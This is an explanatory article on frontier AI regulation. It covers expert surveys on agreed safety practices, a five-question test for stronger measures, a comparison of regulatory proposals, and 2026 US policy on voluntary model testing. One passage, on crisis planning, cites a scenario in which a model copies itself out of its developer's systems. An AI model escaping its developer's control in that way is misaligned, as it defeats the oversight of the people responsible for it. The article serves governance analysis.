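# Frontier AI regulation beyond the practices that practitioners agree on

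## What frontier AI practitioners agree on

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These models write text and software, answer questions in many fields and increasingly carry out long tasks on their own. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) counts a model as frontier if it is no more than a year behind the state of the art, so the boundary moves as models improve. A small number of companies (the developers), including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta, train these models. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists wider access to tools for making deceptive or harmful content and worse threats to national security among the risks.

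Governments, companies and researchers disagree about how far the law should go in controlling frontier AI models, but much less about a set of safety practices that developers should follow. Most practitioners, meaning the people who work on frontier AI safety or governance at developers, universities, think tanks and testing bodies, already accept those practices. Proposals for licences, liability or a halt to development go further. The main evidence of what the accepted practices are and how firmly practitioners agree on them comes from two expert surveys, one from 2023 and one from 2024.

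Four terms recur in them. An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do, especially anything dangerous. For example, testers might give the model a series of computer-intrusion tasks and count how many it completes. In red teaming, people act as adversaries and try whatever they can think of to make the model misbehave, for instance by coaxing it past its refusals. A third-party audit is an outside body's check of a model, or of a developer's safety claims and procedures. The terms overlap, since an auditor may run evaluations or bring in a red team. A developer can also do both on its own model, but that would not be a third-party audit. A safety framework is a developer's published policy that sets out which capabilities trigger which safeguards.

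### The GovAI survey of 2023

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, ran the better-known survey between 26 April and 8 May 2023, about six weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) reports that 51 of the 92 experts invited replied (55.4%). For its comparison of sectors, the paper counts 25 respondents from developers, 13 from academia and 13 from think tanks and nonprofits. The summary *New Survey* lists the 33 respondents who agreed to be named, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, Jason Matheny of the research institute RAND and Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind.

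Respondents rated 30 compulsory statements and up to 20 optional ones, nearly all of the form "AGI labs should" do something. AGI (artificial general intelligence) meant AI that reaches or exceeds human performance across a wide range of cognitive tasks. "AGI labs" meant the companies that aim to build it, plus Microsoft and Meta, which do similar research. Respondents rated each statement from -2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree) or chose "I don't know".

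For the average statement 85.2% of respondents agreed, somewhat or strongly, and 4.6% disagreed. The mean score over the whole list was 1.39. Five practices came out on top:

- assessing a model's risks before deployment
- evaluating it for dangerous capabilities
- commissioning third-party audits of it
- restricting who can use it and how
- commissioning external red teams

Of the 51 respondents, 50 (98%) agreed with each of the five practices. The same share agreed with monitoring released models and with reviewing research for potential harms before publishing it. Nobody disagreed with dangerous-capability evaluations, risk assessments or safety restrictions; for each of these, the remaining respondent was neutral or did not know.

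Support was a little lower for measures that concern how a company is run. Audits of a developer's governance scored 1.3, compared with 1.8 for audits of its models. A board risk committee and a chief risk officer each scored 1.4, and an internal audit team scored 1.3. At the time, Schuett and colleagues found no public evidence that any developer had any of these three.

### Where support was weaker

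The statements at the bottom of the list are more informative than those at the top, because they start to constrain developers or involve other parties. The most disputed statement in the survey was that developers should avoid capability jumps, meaning they should not deploy a model much more capable than any existing one. The statement was optional, and 16.2% disagreed, which is only six of the 37 people who responded to it. Notifying other labs before a deployment had the lowest mean score, 0.4, and was the only practice without majority support.

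The table gives mean scores on the same scale for the statements that matter most to the debate over regulation. A dash means that Schuett and colleagues do not discuss a breakdown by sector.

| What developers should do | All respondents | Developers' staff | Other respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause development on finding sufficiently dangerous capabilities | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| Give independent researchers access to deployed models | 1.2 | 1.4 | academia 1.0, civil society 0.8 |
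| Register large training runs with a state body | 1.1 | – | – |
| Treat internal deployment like external deployment | 1.0 | – | – |
| Notify a state body before deploying a powerful model | 0.9 | 0.5 | academia 1.5, civil society 1.0 |
| Let other labs' researchers scrutinise models before deployment | 0.7 | 1.2 | academia 0.3, civil society 0.2 |
| Avoid capability jumps | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 |

On average, respondents leaned towards notifying a government before deploying a model and registering large training runs with one, though less strongly than they supported audits or red teaming. Support was weak among respondents whose employers would have to do the reporting. Schuett and colleagues suspect that respondents did not know which state body should handle registration, which the survey deliberately left open.

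Developers' staff were more supportive than academics and civil society of scrutiny by rival labs and access for independent researchers. They were less supportive only of measures that involved the state or a stop to development, which suggests that they don't dislike outside control in general. This reading is tentative because no difference between sectors on any single statement was statistically significant, including the one-point gap between developers' staff and academics on notifying a state body and the half-point gap on pausing.

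The groups differed significantly only in their average ratings across all the statements. Developers' staff averaged 1.54, civil society 1.36 and academics 1.16. The gaps between developers' staff and each of the other two groups were statistically significant, but the gap between academics and civil society was not. The significance test should carry limited weight because it pooled individual ratings. Several dozen answers from one person counted as separate pieces of evidence, which makes significance easier to reach than in a comparison of 25 people with 13.

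### The 2024 survey of mitigations

*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer et al., 2024) reports a second survey, in which 76 of the 303 invited experts rated how effective 27 measures would be against four areas of risk: critical infrastructure; democratic processes; bias and discrimination; and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm. The pool was therefore wider than GovAI's, including people who know power grids or elections as well as AI models.

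Three familiar measures stood out: pre-deployment risk assessments, third-party audits before deployment, and reporting safety incidents together with sharing security information. More than 60% of experts agreed with each of them in every risk area. Between 51% and 78%, depending on the area, also supported a much more intrusive measure, which would require developers to halt at thresholds set by a third party.

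That last range shows that many experts did not consider a mandatory halt technically absurd, even though it goes well past what most developers had accepted in 2024. It does not show that they support one, for two reasons. Uuk and colleagues told respondents to assume that each measure had legal force and was backed by a competent regulator, the two things that opponents of such rules doubt most. They also caution that rating a measure as effective is different from endorsing it. An expert may believe that a halt threshold would reduce the risk of a biological attack and still oppose it because of, say, its cost or the power it gives to whoever sets the threshold.

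### Criticism of the surveys

The Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research, had two evaluators assess the GovAI paper. Pacchiardi and Reinstein (2025) report in *Evaluation Summary and Metrics* that both rated the paper highly and thought it valuable for policy, and they disclose a minor conflict of interest in the second evaluation. Both evaluators also found weaknesses that affect how much readers can rely on the 98% figures.

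One concern, raised in The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance"* (2025), is that safety-minded respondents may have been over-represented. The evaluation also points to the large share who worked for developers. Schuett and colleagues had already conceded much of this. They wrote that their choice of experts was subjective and probably favoured people they knew of, that those who replied may differ from those who did not, and that the list leaned towards specialists in AGI safety and governance. They argued that the field was small and that the 92 invitations covered a large part of its leading figures. That is a fair defence if the aim is to learn what this field thinks, but the survey is little help to anyone who wants to know what AI researchers in general think, or engineers from aviation or nuclear power, whom the team itself said a later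 survey should include.

GovAI drew the statements from proposals in the literature, discussions with experts and, in many cases, what developers already did or had announced. The second evaluator, quoted in *Unjournal evaluation of Towards best practices in AGI safety*, noted that developers' staff may therefore have been agreeing with their own employers' practices. This would explain the higher average among developers' staff at least as well as Schuett and colleagues' preferred explanation, that people closer to the technology endorse the practices more strongly, and the data can't be used to tell which is right.

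The survey's wording is also a concern, because almost nobody in the field would disagree that labs should assess risks before deploying powerful models. The first evaluator observed that such items record agreement in principle without making respondents weigh trade-offs, and asked whether support for audits and red teaming would survive if they delayed product releases considerably. Respondents also answered quickly, which adds to the concern. They took a median of 11 minutes to give about 45 ratings each, or roughly 15 seconds per practice. Schuett and colleagues agree that the abstract phrasing probably raised the scores, but they call the result "a feature, not a bug" because they see finding out which ideas have broad support as the first step, and working out the details as the next.

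The reply is reasonable as a research plan, but it limits what anyone can infer from the numbers until the research is done. For example, a respondent who strongly agreed in 2023 that labs should commission audits could have meant a demanding inspection or a perfunctory one. *Frontier AI Auditing*, published almost three years later, still treats it as an open question which standards auditors should apply beyond a company's own policies and existing regulation, and it warns against rewarding companies for submitting to shallow audits by unqualified auditors.

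GovAI's workshop on 5 May 2023, which 21 of the invited experts attended, covered drawbacks that the questionnaire left out. Participants said best practices might fail to spread because a company may give up profit for safety only if its rivals do the same, competition law may hinder cooperation, and a risk that a developer has documented and disclosed may later be used as evidence in a lawsuit. Several participants wanted enforcement, by a third party or through binding rules.

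For regulation, the most important limit is that neither Schuett and colleagues nor Uuk and colleagues asked whether the law should require the measures in their surveys. The GovAI statements are about what companies should do, and a person can hold that every developer should hire a red team while thinking that a statute on red teaming would be clumsy or premature. Schuett and colleagues describe a sequence in which companies experiment, best practices emerge, standards bodies adopt them, and legislators finally write them into law. They meant their survey to help with the second step, though they hoped it would inform the later ones. Uuk and colleagues asked whether the measures would work if the law required them.

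Only a quarter of those invited to the 2024 survey took part. Three of its authors worked at the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that had called in 2023 for a pause in training the most powerful models. Their affiliation does not discredit the answers, but it may have influenced who chose to reply.

### Later surveys and written commitments

Both surveys are now dated. GovAI's respondents answered before most developers had a safety framework, and they were thinking of models far weaker than those of 2026. Nobody appears to have put the same 50 statements to a new group since, although the Unjournal's editors called for a follow-up with more careful sampling and question design.

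The closest follow-up, *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025), has the same lead author but covers thresholds, which are points fixed in advance above which a developer must take additional precautions. The survey ran in September and October 2024. It invited 379 experts, drawn largely from the expert network of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, and 166 of them responded to its 98 statements. Respondents wanted thresholds that outsiders can verify (mean 1.56 on the same scale) and that governments can enforce (1.46). They firmly rejected letting AI companies set thresholds alone (-1.43) and more mildly rejected letting governments do so alone (-0.42). Among the statements they disagreed on most was whether a capability threshold should determine if development pauses.

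This survey also offers some evidence on the gap that GovAI could not confirm. Private-sector respondents were less supportive than the others of notifying an independent public body when a model exceeds a capability threshold (0.5 against 1.33), and the confidence interval for the difference excludes zero. The comparison is inexact, because the private sector includes more than the staff of frontier developers, and reporting a breached threshold is a narrower duty than reporting every powerful deployment. Still, the difference runs in the same direction as in 2023, which makes chance a less likely explanation for the earlier result. Schuett and colleagues admit that they never asked whether thresholds are a good idea, and that their questionnaire may have suggested that they are.

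*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by Saeri and 187 co-authors, reports a more recent and larger study that asked who should be responsible for dealing with AI risks. It was a three-round Delphi study, in which the same experts answer repeatedly and can revise their views after seeing the group's. The 272 participants rated 24 risks in late 2025. They assigned the most responsibility both to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governance actors such as governments, regulators and standards bodies. The study did not ask which practices developers should follow, so it neither confirms nor overturns the 2023 consensus.

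Developers have put much of the GovAI list into writing. In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta, made voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised to have their models red-teamed internally and externally before release, protect model weights (the files that make up a trained model) from theft, share information about risks, give outsiders ways to report vulnerabilities, and report publicly on what their models can and cannot do. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. These go further in that each signatory agreed to publish a safety framework, to name the thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risk below them.

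Companies then published frameworks, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites those of Google DeepMind, Microsoft, the Canadian developer Cohere and the Emirati company G42. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, compared the published policies in 2025 and found several common elements: capability thresholds, evaluations to detect when a model reaches them, safeguards on deployment, security for model weights, and conditions for halting. These common elements do not show whether companies will follow their policies under commercial pressure.

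The two sets of commitments only partly match the surveys. They explicitly cover risk assessment, dangerous-capability evaluations, red teaming and security. They are weaker on third-party audits, which 98% of GovAI's respondents wanted. Under the Seoul text, companies are to consider the results of external evaluations "as appropriate". Neither set requires developers to register training runs or notify a government before each release, measures that had drawn lukewarm support from developers' staff or from respondents as a whole.

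In Europe, the agreed practices have also begun to matter legally. A code of practice details what the EU's AI Act requires of general-purpose models. *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* (Eder, Oueslati et al., 2026) explains that companies that sign the code's safety and security chapter must meet the "state of the art" in managing the most serious risks. Someone has to decide what the state of the art is, and what practitioners agree on is an obvious place to look.

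## How to tell when a measure goes beyond the agreed practices

A lawmaker can take an agreed practice such as the third-party audit and turn it into something that many practitioners would resist, without changing its name. An audit that a company buys for its own information is very different from one that it must pass before it may release a model. Five questions bring out such differences:

1. Does the measure require something that is not among the agreed practices?
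2. Is it legally binding?
3. Does someone other than the developer decide?
4. Does it reach training or internal deployment, rather than release only?
5. Does failure stop the developer, limit it or cost it something?

Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model inside the company, often before public release. If the answer to any of the five questions is yes, the proposal is a stronger measure, one that goes beyond the agreed practices. One yes can matter more than the other four together, so the number of yeses is not a score.

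The test is this reference's own, and no statute or survey uses it. State lawmakers in the US introduced over 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) sorts such legislation by the harm it addresses, the factors that should guide its design and the actor it targets. These categories help separate a bill on deepfakes from one on rogue AI systems, but two bills could address the same harm and target the same companies even if only one of them forbids a release without permission.

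### Borderline cases

It is sometimes hard to say whether a requirement goes beyond the agreed practices, because the list of those practices has no clear boundary. In the survey by Schuett and colleagues, 78% of respondents agreed that developers should register large training runs with a state body, and 73% agreed that they should notify one before deploying a powerful model. With a cut-off at 75%, only registration would count as agreed, but the difference is three people out of 51, so both measures are borderline.

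Legal force is usually easier to establish. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) covers the laws that California, New York and Illinois have enacted on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Two other Californian laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, are harder to classify. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, Governor Gavin Newsom signed them in September 2026, and they regulate who may audit AI systems but do not require developers to commission an audit. Having an audit can still help to reduce a developer's liability if its AI causes harm.

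An ordinary outside auditor checks a model and writes a report, and the developer decides what to do about it. The developer has the final say unless an auditor, regulator or court can overrule it.

Timing is a difficult test to apply because a few agreed practices already cover the training stage. In the GovAI survey, 94% of respondents agreed that developers should assess risks before training a powerful model, so a voluntary assessment of that kind is not a stronger measure just because it comes early. It makes more sense to compare a measure with the agreed form of the same practice. The agreed form of an audit takes place before deployment, so an audit of a training run goes further. New York provides a clearer example of a binding duty that covers activity inside the company. According to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, the largest developers will have to send the state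 regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, and the current guidance sets quarterly deadlines.

A developer can fail by not carrying out a procedure, or by carrying it out and finding that the model is dangerous. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that New York's penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. But a developer that reports a serious incident on time has met its duty to report, however bad the incident was. California's SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have made the danger itself a reason to restrict a model. *AI Governance at the Frontier* (Narayanan, Ji and colleagues, 2025) summarises the bill's central rule as forbidding a developer to use a model or make it available if that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties.

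Pausing is borderline for a related reason. Most of GovAI's respondents agreed that a developer should pause development when it finds sufficiently dangerous capabilities, so pausing alone doesn't put a measure beyond the agreed practices. In that version, the developer judges its own model and decides to pause. Uuk and colleagues asked their respondents about a halt backed by law, at thresholds set by a third party, which takes both the judgement and the choice away from the developer.

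### One audit in four versions

The third-party audit is a good example for applying all five questions, partly because so many people now want one. In *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, surveys American proposals from state and federal bills, executive actions and industry.

Suppose a developer hires an outside firm to examine a model shortly before release. The developer picks the firm, agrees on the scope with it, reads the report and decides whether to release the model. The answer to every question is no for this arrangement, which practitioners overwhelmingly endorse.

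Suppose next that a law requires the audit and penalizes developers that skip it. Illinois has chosen something close to this. In *United States*, an overview of American frontier AI rules, the lawyer Jonathan Tam describes annual independent compliance audits there from 2028. A compliance audit shows whether a developer has met its obligations, not whether its model is safe. Under such a law, the developer still decides whether to release the model, and could do so even after a damning report, as long as it did whatever the law requires about the findings.

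A third version of the law forbids release until the auditor is satisfied, so the auditor decides whether the product goes out, not the developer. This makes the audit part of an approval regime, a rule under which a model may not be trained, used or released until a designated body permits it. The auditors might run the same tests as before, but their mistakes would matter more, because they could delay a harmless product or give a dangerous one official clearance. They would also need a pass mark to decide when a model's weaknesses are serious enough to block release, whereas auditors who only give advice can describe the weaknesses without making that judgment.

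Finally, the law extends the veto to training runs. Before a run starts there is no model to test, so the auditors have to judge the developer's plan: how much computation the developer intends to use, how well it can protect the trained model from theft, what can be inferred about the model from smaller ones, and what would make it stop the run. Once training is under way, the auditors can test unfinished versions. The audit that practitioners agreed on includes none of this, so the requirement itself is new and the answer to all five questions is yes.

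The changes don't have to come in this order, and some don't require a law. A developer could give an outside auditor a veto by contract, or invite one to observe a training run. Either would be a stronger measure, even though the developer volunteered for it.

### Thirteen proposals compared

The table applies the questions to one common form of each proposal. Strict liability is a duty to pay for harm whether or not the developer was careless. Training compute is the amount of computation used to train a model. Superintelligence is AI that far surpasses people at almost every intellectual task.

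| Proposal | Requires something new? | Legally binding? | Someone else decides? | Reaches training or internal deployment? | What failure brings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary incident reporting | No | No | No | No | Nothing |
| Compulsory incident reporting | No | Yes | No | Varies | Fine for not reporting |
| Compulsory safety framework | No | Yes | No | Varies | Fine for not publishing |
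| Compulsory risk summaries on internal use | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | Fine for not filing |
| Compulsory annual audit | No | Yes | No | Varies | Penalty for skipping it |
| Registration of large training runs | Borderline | Yes | No | Yes | Penalty for not registering |
| Shared registry of crisis plans | Yes | Optional | No | Varies | Loss of a deposit, in the strictest form |
| Customer checks by sellers of computing power | Yes | Yes | Yes, the seller | Yes | Loss of access to computing power |
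| Compulsory shutdown capability | Yes | Yes | Varies | Yes | Penalty for lacking it |
| Licence before release | Partly | Yes | Yes, the licensing body | No | No release |
| Strict liability for catastrophes | Yes | Yes | Only afterwards, in court | Varies | Damages |
| Cap on training compute | Yes | Yes | Yes, lawmakers | Yes | No training above the cap |
| Ban on superintelligence | Yes | Yes | Yes, lawmakers | Yes | No development |

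Some of these entries are debatable. A licence counts as only partly new because, although the need for permission is new, the regulator may rely on evaluations that developers already run. Strict liability leaves a developer free to train and release any model, but the prospect of paying for a catastrophe could affect a company more than several of the reporting duties combined.

Real bills usually contain several of these measures, so it makes sense to apply the questions to each provision separately. SB 1047 combined a safety protocol, third-party audits and whistleblower protections with customer checks by computing companies and a requirement to be able to shut a model down. Someone could support its audits and oppose its shutdown rule. California's latest recommendations also combine several measures. Varona (2026), in *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*, reports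 that on 18 November 2026 the state proposed safety and security standards, continuing oversight of developers and ways to respond to emergencies.

### Experts' doubts about compulsory measures

The most direct evidence of what experts think of compulsory measures comes from *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, a RAND study by Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar published in March 2026. In a three-round online Delphi study in January and February 2025, 24 US-based experts in AI technology and policy evaluated 11 categories of legal and policy measures. These measures might give developers a reason to reduce the likelihood of catastrophes such as cyberattacks, the misuse of AI to make bioweapons and the loss of human control over AI.

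The experts were not optimistic about the 11 categories overall. They found voluntary safety standards and incentives to find and disclose risks the most promising. They found the stricter categories the least promising, including mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions on particular actors. They also thought the federal government was unlikely to adopt comprehensive measures within five to ten years. Romanosky and colleagues conclude that decision-makers may do better to focus on the promising categories that don't need federal involvement.

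The study covered both desirability and feasibility. Roughly, a measure is desirable if things would go better with it, and feasible if somebody could get it adopted and make it work. The experts considered most categories uncertain on both counts. The doubts that grew between the first and last rounds were about feasibility, and they grew for most categories. RAND's summary ranks the categories by how promising they are, without rating desirability and feasibility separately. Mandatory audits rank low, which could mean that the experts thought them a bad idea, or a good idea that Congress would never pass. The experts' pessimism about federal action fits the second explanation but doesn't prove it.

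It is also unclear why the doubts grew. The experts may have persuaded one another, as a Delphi study allows, but the rounds also coincided with the first weeks of a new US administration, which alone could have lowered expectations of new federal rules.

These results do not necessarily contradict the GovAI survey, in which nearly everyone wanted developers to commission audits, because the two groups of experts were different and GovAI did not ask about the law. A legal duty to have an audit requires a standard that applies to every developer, enough qualified auditors who are independent of the companies, and a regulator able to notice a poor audit. Voluntary audits can do without these things, so an expert may favour audits but doubt that the conditions for a legal duty exist.

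Compulsion can also change how a developer behaves during the audit. A company has some reason to show the auditor its worst problems when it has paid for advice, but a reason to hide them when it faces a penalty. This may be part of why incentives to find and disclose risks did so well in the RAND study. The near-term improvements that Romanosky and colleagues suggest include well-structured disclosure programmes and legal safe harbours, which protect researchers from legal action when they look for dangerous flaws.

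In the survey by Uuk and colleagues, respondents could take legal force and a competent regulator for granted. They rated audits highly and judged a broad range of the measures technically feasible. If the two groups are even roughly comparable, the doubts in the RAND study are probably more about institutions and politics than about whether anyone knows how to examine a model.

The RAND panel was small and entirely American, and it answered before any of the three states had passed its frontier AI law. Its forecast has held up fairly well so far. Tam describes a federal approach that still relies on voluntary safeguards, while bills on audits, incident reporting, evaluations before deployment and shutdown have yet to become law. The states have moved first, as Romanosky and colleagues thought they might. But Illinois has enacted compulsory audits, which belong to a category the panel rated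 among the least promising. The Illinois law shows that at least one state can pass such a mandate, but it isn't evidence that the audits will make a catastrophe less likely.

### What the agreed practices leave undone

The five questions are only useful once somebody has made a proposal, and one way to find more proposals is to look for gaps in the agreed practices. Schuett and colleagues asked respondents what their survey had missed and received 50 more suggestions. Most came from one person each, so they are weak evidence of what the field believes, but several go well beyond the original list. One respondent proposed that developers should consider caps on model size, and another proposed holding developers to mandatory standards of interpretability, meaning how far people can understand a model's inner workings. Two wanted a merge-and-assist clause, which is a developer's promise to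 stop competing with a rival that is close to building AGI safely and to help it instead.

Mengesha (2026) argues more systematically, in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, that developers' safety frameworks concentrate on preventing harm, through evaluations, conditions on deployment and limits on use, and neglect what happens when prevention fails. The frameworks' triggers are internal to each company and treat each type of hazard separately. His examples of cases they don't cover include a cyberattack that disables biosafety controls in a laboratory and a model that copies itself out of a developer's systems but fails to improve itself further. In such a crisis, developers, cloud companies and governments might be discussing their plans with one another for the first time.

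His explanation is that a company that slows development or keeps staff ready for an emergency bears the whole cost, while the benefit is spread across society. Each company therefore does too little and hopes that the others will do more. Publishing a precise plan also reduces the flexibility a company may want when dealing with regulators and competitors.

Other dangerous fields have built institutions for this problem. Under the International Health Regulations, countries must report certain health threats within fixed times. The nuclear industry has a standard scale for classifying accidents, so nobody has to negotiate the meaning of a warning in the middle of one. Mengesha proposes an equivalent for AI, which he calls a Scenario Response Registry, and it would work in four steps:

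1. An independent panel writes a set of crisis scenarios.
2. Developers, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies each file a plan that states what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they have set aside.
3. A public authority compares the plans and looks for gaps and overlaps.
4. Exercises and real incidents lead to new scenarios and better plans.

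In its simplest form, the registry needs only willing participants, a set of scenarios, a reviewing body and regular exercises. Even if joining were voluntary, it would be a stronger measure because it requires something new. Mengesha also describes tougher incentives, including a bond that a company would forfeit if it failed to act when its own trigger was met.

The gap is real but somewhat narrower than the paper implies. Nearly all of GovAI's respondents agreed that developers should have and practise an emergency response plan, and should report accidents and near misses to the state and other labs. But those practices don't give an organisation any way to learn beforehand what the others would do, and the registry might not either. Mengesha himself warns that the panel might choose the wrong scenarios, that companies might file plans they have no ability or intention to carry out, and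 that tidy filings might create false confidence. Regulated companies might also capture the process by narrowing the range of threats it considers.

### What each proposal takes for granted

Another approach is to look at what must be true for a proposal to work. Narayanan and colleagues, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applied it to five US proposals from 2023 and 2024:

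- OpenAI's account of its own approach to frontier risk
- *Zero Trust AI Governance*, by the AI Now Institute and two other civil society groups
- *Frontier AI Regulation*, a paper by 24 scholars
- California's SB 1047
- a framework for extreme risks from four US senators

For each proposal they asked which risks matter, who should have primary oversight, whether the people given tasks could perform them, and whether the proposed tools would achieve the aim. They found more common ground on processes than on techniques. All five proposals rely on safety standards or risk management frameworks, and on developers, users and government sharing information. Only two or three of the five depend on methods for preventing model theft, tracing harm back to an AI system or monitoring who uses large amounts of computing power.

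A good way to find stronger measures is to look for assumptions that set one proposal apart from the others. Of the five proposals, only SB 1047 depends on a developer being able to shut a model down completely and on a computing company being able to cut a customer off. The scholars and the senators both propose licences, which work only if a regulator can withhold one for good reasons without shutting out smaller companies. OpenAI's document differs in the opposite direction, because it is the only one that leaves most oversight to industry. It also places more of its safeguards at deployment than during development.

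This comparison is a limited guide to the debate. Narayanan and colleagues chose one proposal from each of five sectors and do not claim that each represents its sector. They also did not set out to judge the proposals' merits. If a proposal does not mention an assumption, its writers do not necessarily reject it.

Their most useful finding for the argument over audits is that four of the five proposals need a third-party auditing industry with the capacity and access to do the job. They cite research that found serious obstacles to creating such an industry, including auditors who lack independence and audit standards with a poorly defined scope. Weak auditors would be a problem under any of the four versions of the audit described above, but they would do more damage if they had more authority. An incompetent auditor with a legal veto can clear a dangerous model or block a safe one, while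 one that a developer hires voluntarily just produces a bad report.

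## Leave the agreed practices voluntary

One reason to leave the agreed practices voluntary is that badly designed tests, outdated thresholds and weak auditors do less damage when they have no legal force. People who take this view generally want developers to run evaluations, hire auditors and fix the problems they find, but they don't want the state to require it. Some think a law would come too early, and others think it would do harm whenever it came. The US federal government has chosen the voluntary approach for most purposes, so it is the best example of how that approach works.

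### The case against compulsion

A law that requires a test has to define the test, the models it applies to and the result that counts as failing. The science of testing may be too young to support those definitions. *The AI Safety Executive Order That Wasn't* (Lee, 2026) describes three kinds of trigger that proposals have used: the cost of the computing power behind a model, its performance on tests such as finding software vulnerabilities, and its number of commercial users. A cost trigger can miss a cheap but capable model. A count of users would have missed Mythos, a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026 and gave to only a small group of partners because it was so good at hacking. If legislators choose the wrong trigger, developers must spend their effort on the wrong models until the law changes.

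Even a well-chosen rule may not suit the next generation of models. *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model* (Sanger, 2026) reports that the Biden White House in 2023 and the Trump White House in 2026 both turned to voluntary commitments because they believed federal rules could not keep up with new models. Companies can revise a shared standard at a meeting, while changing a statute usually takes another vote.

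Supporters also argue that developers know their own systems best. The White House Accord, which six companies signed in September 2026, says that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". Developers can examine unfinished versions of a model and usage records that outsiders rarely get. This is a good reason to let them design many of the tests, but a weaker reason to let them decide which results are acceptable. In a 2024 survey by Schuett and colleagues, experts firmly rejected letting companies set thresholds alone.

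Customers and insurers may already penalise careless developers. A bank that fears a data breach can choose another supplier, and an insurer that would have to pay for the breach can demand evidence of good controls. At the signing of the Accord, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said, "Safety is how trust is earned." Lee lists insurance and contracts among the instruments filling the gap left by federal law, but gives no example of an insurer that has changed a frontier developer's behaviour.

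The most influential argument in Washington is that mandatory review would shrink the American lead over China, and with it a military and economic advantage, because American developers would have to wait for a review and Chinese developers would not. President Donald Trump told reporters in May 2026 that he did not want to do "anything that's going to get in the way of that lead". Voluntary American testing does not cover Chinese models either. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer says such testing was never the right tool for the open models of the Chinese companies Moonshot and Alibaba.

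The arguments about rules becoming outdated and about China are strongest against rules that set a fixed pass mark or make developers wait a long time for permission. Neither counts for much against a duty to publish a safety framework or report serious incidents, because such a duty leaves most of the technical detail to the developer and need not delay a release.

### The draft order of May 2026

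Mythos made it harder for the administration to leave testing entirely to companies. Officials drafted an executive order under which developers could submit their most advanced models to national security agencies up to 90 days before release. According to Lee, the draft expressly ruled out penalties, licensing and compulsory clearance. Kahn (2026) reports in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* that Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated they were in favour.

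Trump called off the signing on 21 May, hours before the ceremony. Mitchell's *Why Trump Delayed an Executive Order to Protect America From Cyber Threats* (2026) quotes him as saying that the order "could have been a blocker". In Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026), some people familiar with the plans said instead that the reason was that several chief executives could not attend.

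Kahn attributes the decision to last-minute lobbying by the investor David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser until March, and by Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, who both run companies that develop frontier models. PYMNTS notes that Musk publicly disputed that he had pushed to shelve the order. According to press accounts that Kahn cites, Sacks feared that voluntary vetting would in effect be a licensing regime and that a later administration could easily make it compulsory.

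Voluntary testing could become compulsory in practice even without a penalty for refusing. Once most developers submit their models, a company that refuses may look reckless to customers and officials, and it may decide that it has no real choice. But it is hard to object to voluntary testing for this reason and still rely on reputation to keep developers careful, because reputation works through the same social pressure.

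### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed a revised version on 2 June, 12 days after dropping the first. It cut the longest review from 90 days to 30, which lawyers interviewed for Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026) describe as a response to industry's concerns. The order opens with the administration's general view: "we refuse to stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation." Its full text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up the testing in four steps:

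1. Federal agencies develop a classified set of tests for advanced cyber capabilities, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is building meets that threshold.
3. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
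4. The developer and the government work together to choose those partners, with the aim of strengthening the security of critical infrastructure.

The 30-day period therefore comes before the first limited release, which may happen well before the public can use the model. Only cyber capabilities count towards the threshold, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but is poor at hacking would fall outside the scheme.

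The order does not penalise a developer that declines to take part or that releases its model after a worrying result. It also says that nothing in its section on testing authorises a compulsory licence or clearance for new models. That clause does not bind Congress, and a later president could replace the order, so Sacks's second fear still applies. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) considers the order voluntary in form but notes that it creates a substantial system for reviewing models before release.

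The administration completed the detailed framework in August and kept it secret. Only participating companies get the details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). People briefed on the framework told Axios that it covers only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, and that it doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" (*Scoop*, 2026). One source said the framework relied on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces". Secrecy may keep hostile states from learning what the NSA tests for. But it also keeps customers and researchers from judging how much a company's participation is worth, and the market can't reward careful developers if buyers can't identify them.

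### Testing agreements with CAISI

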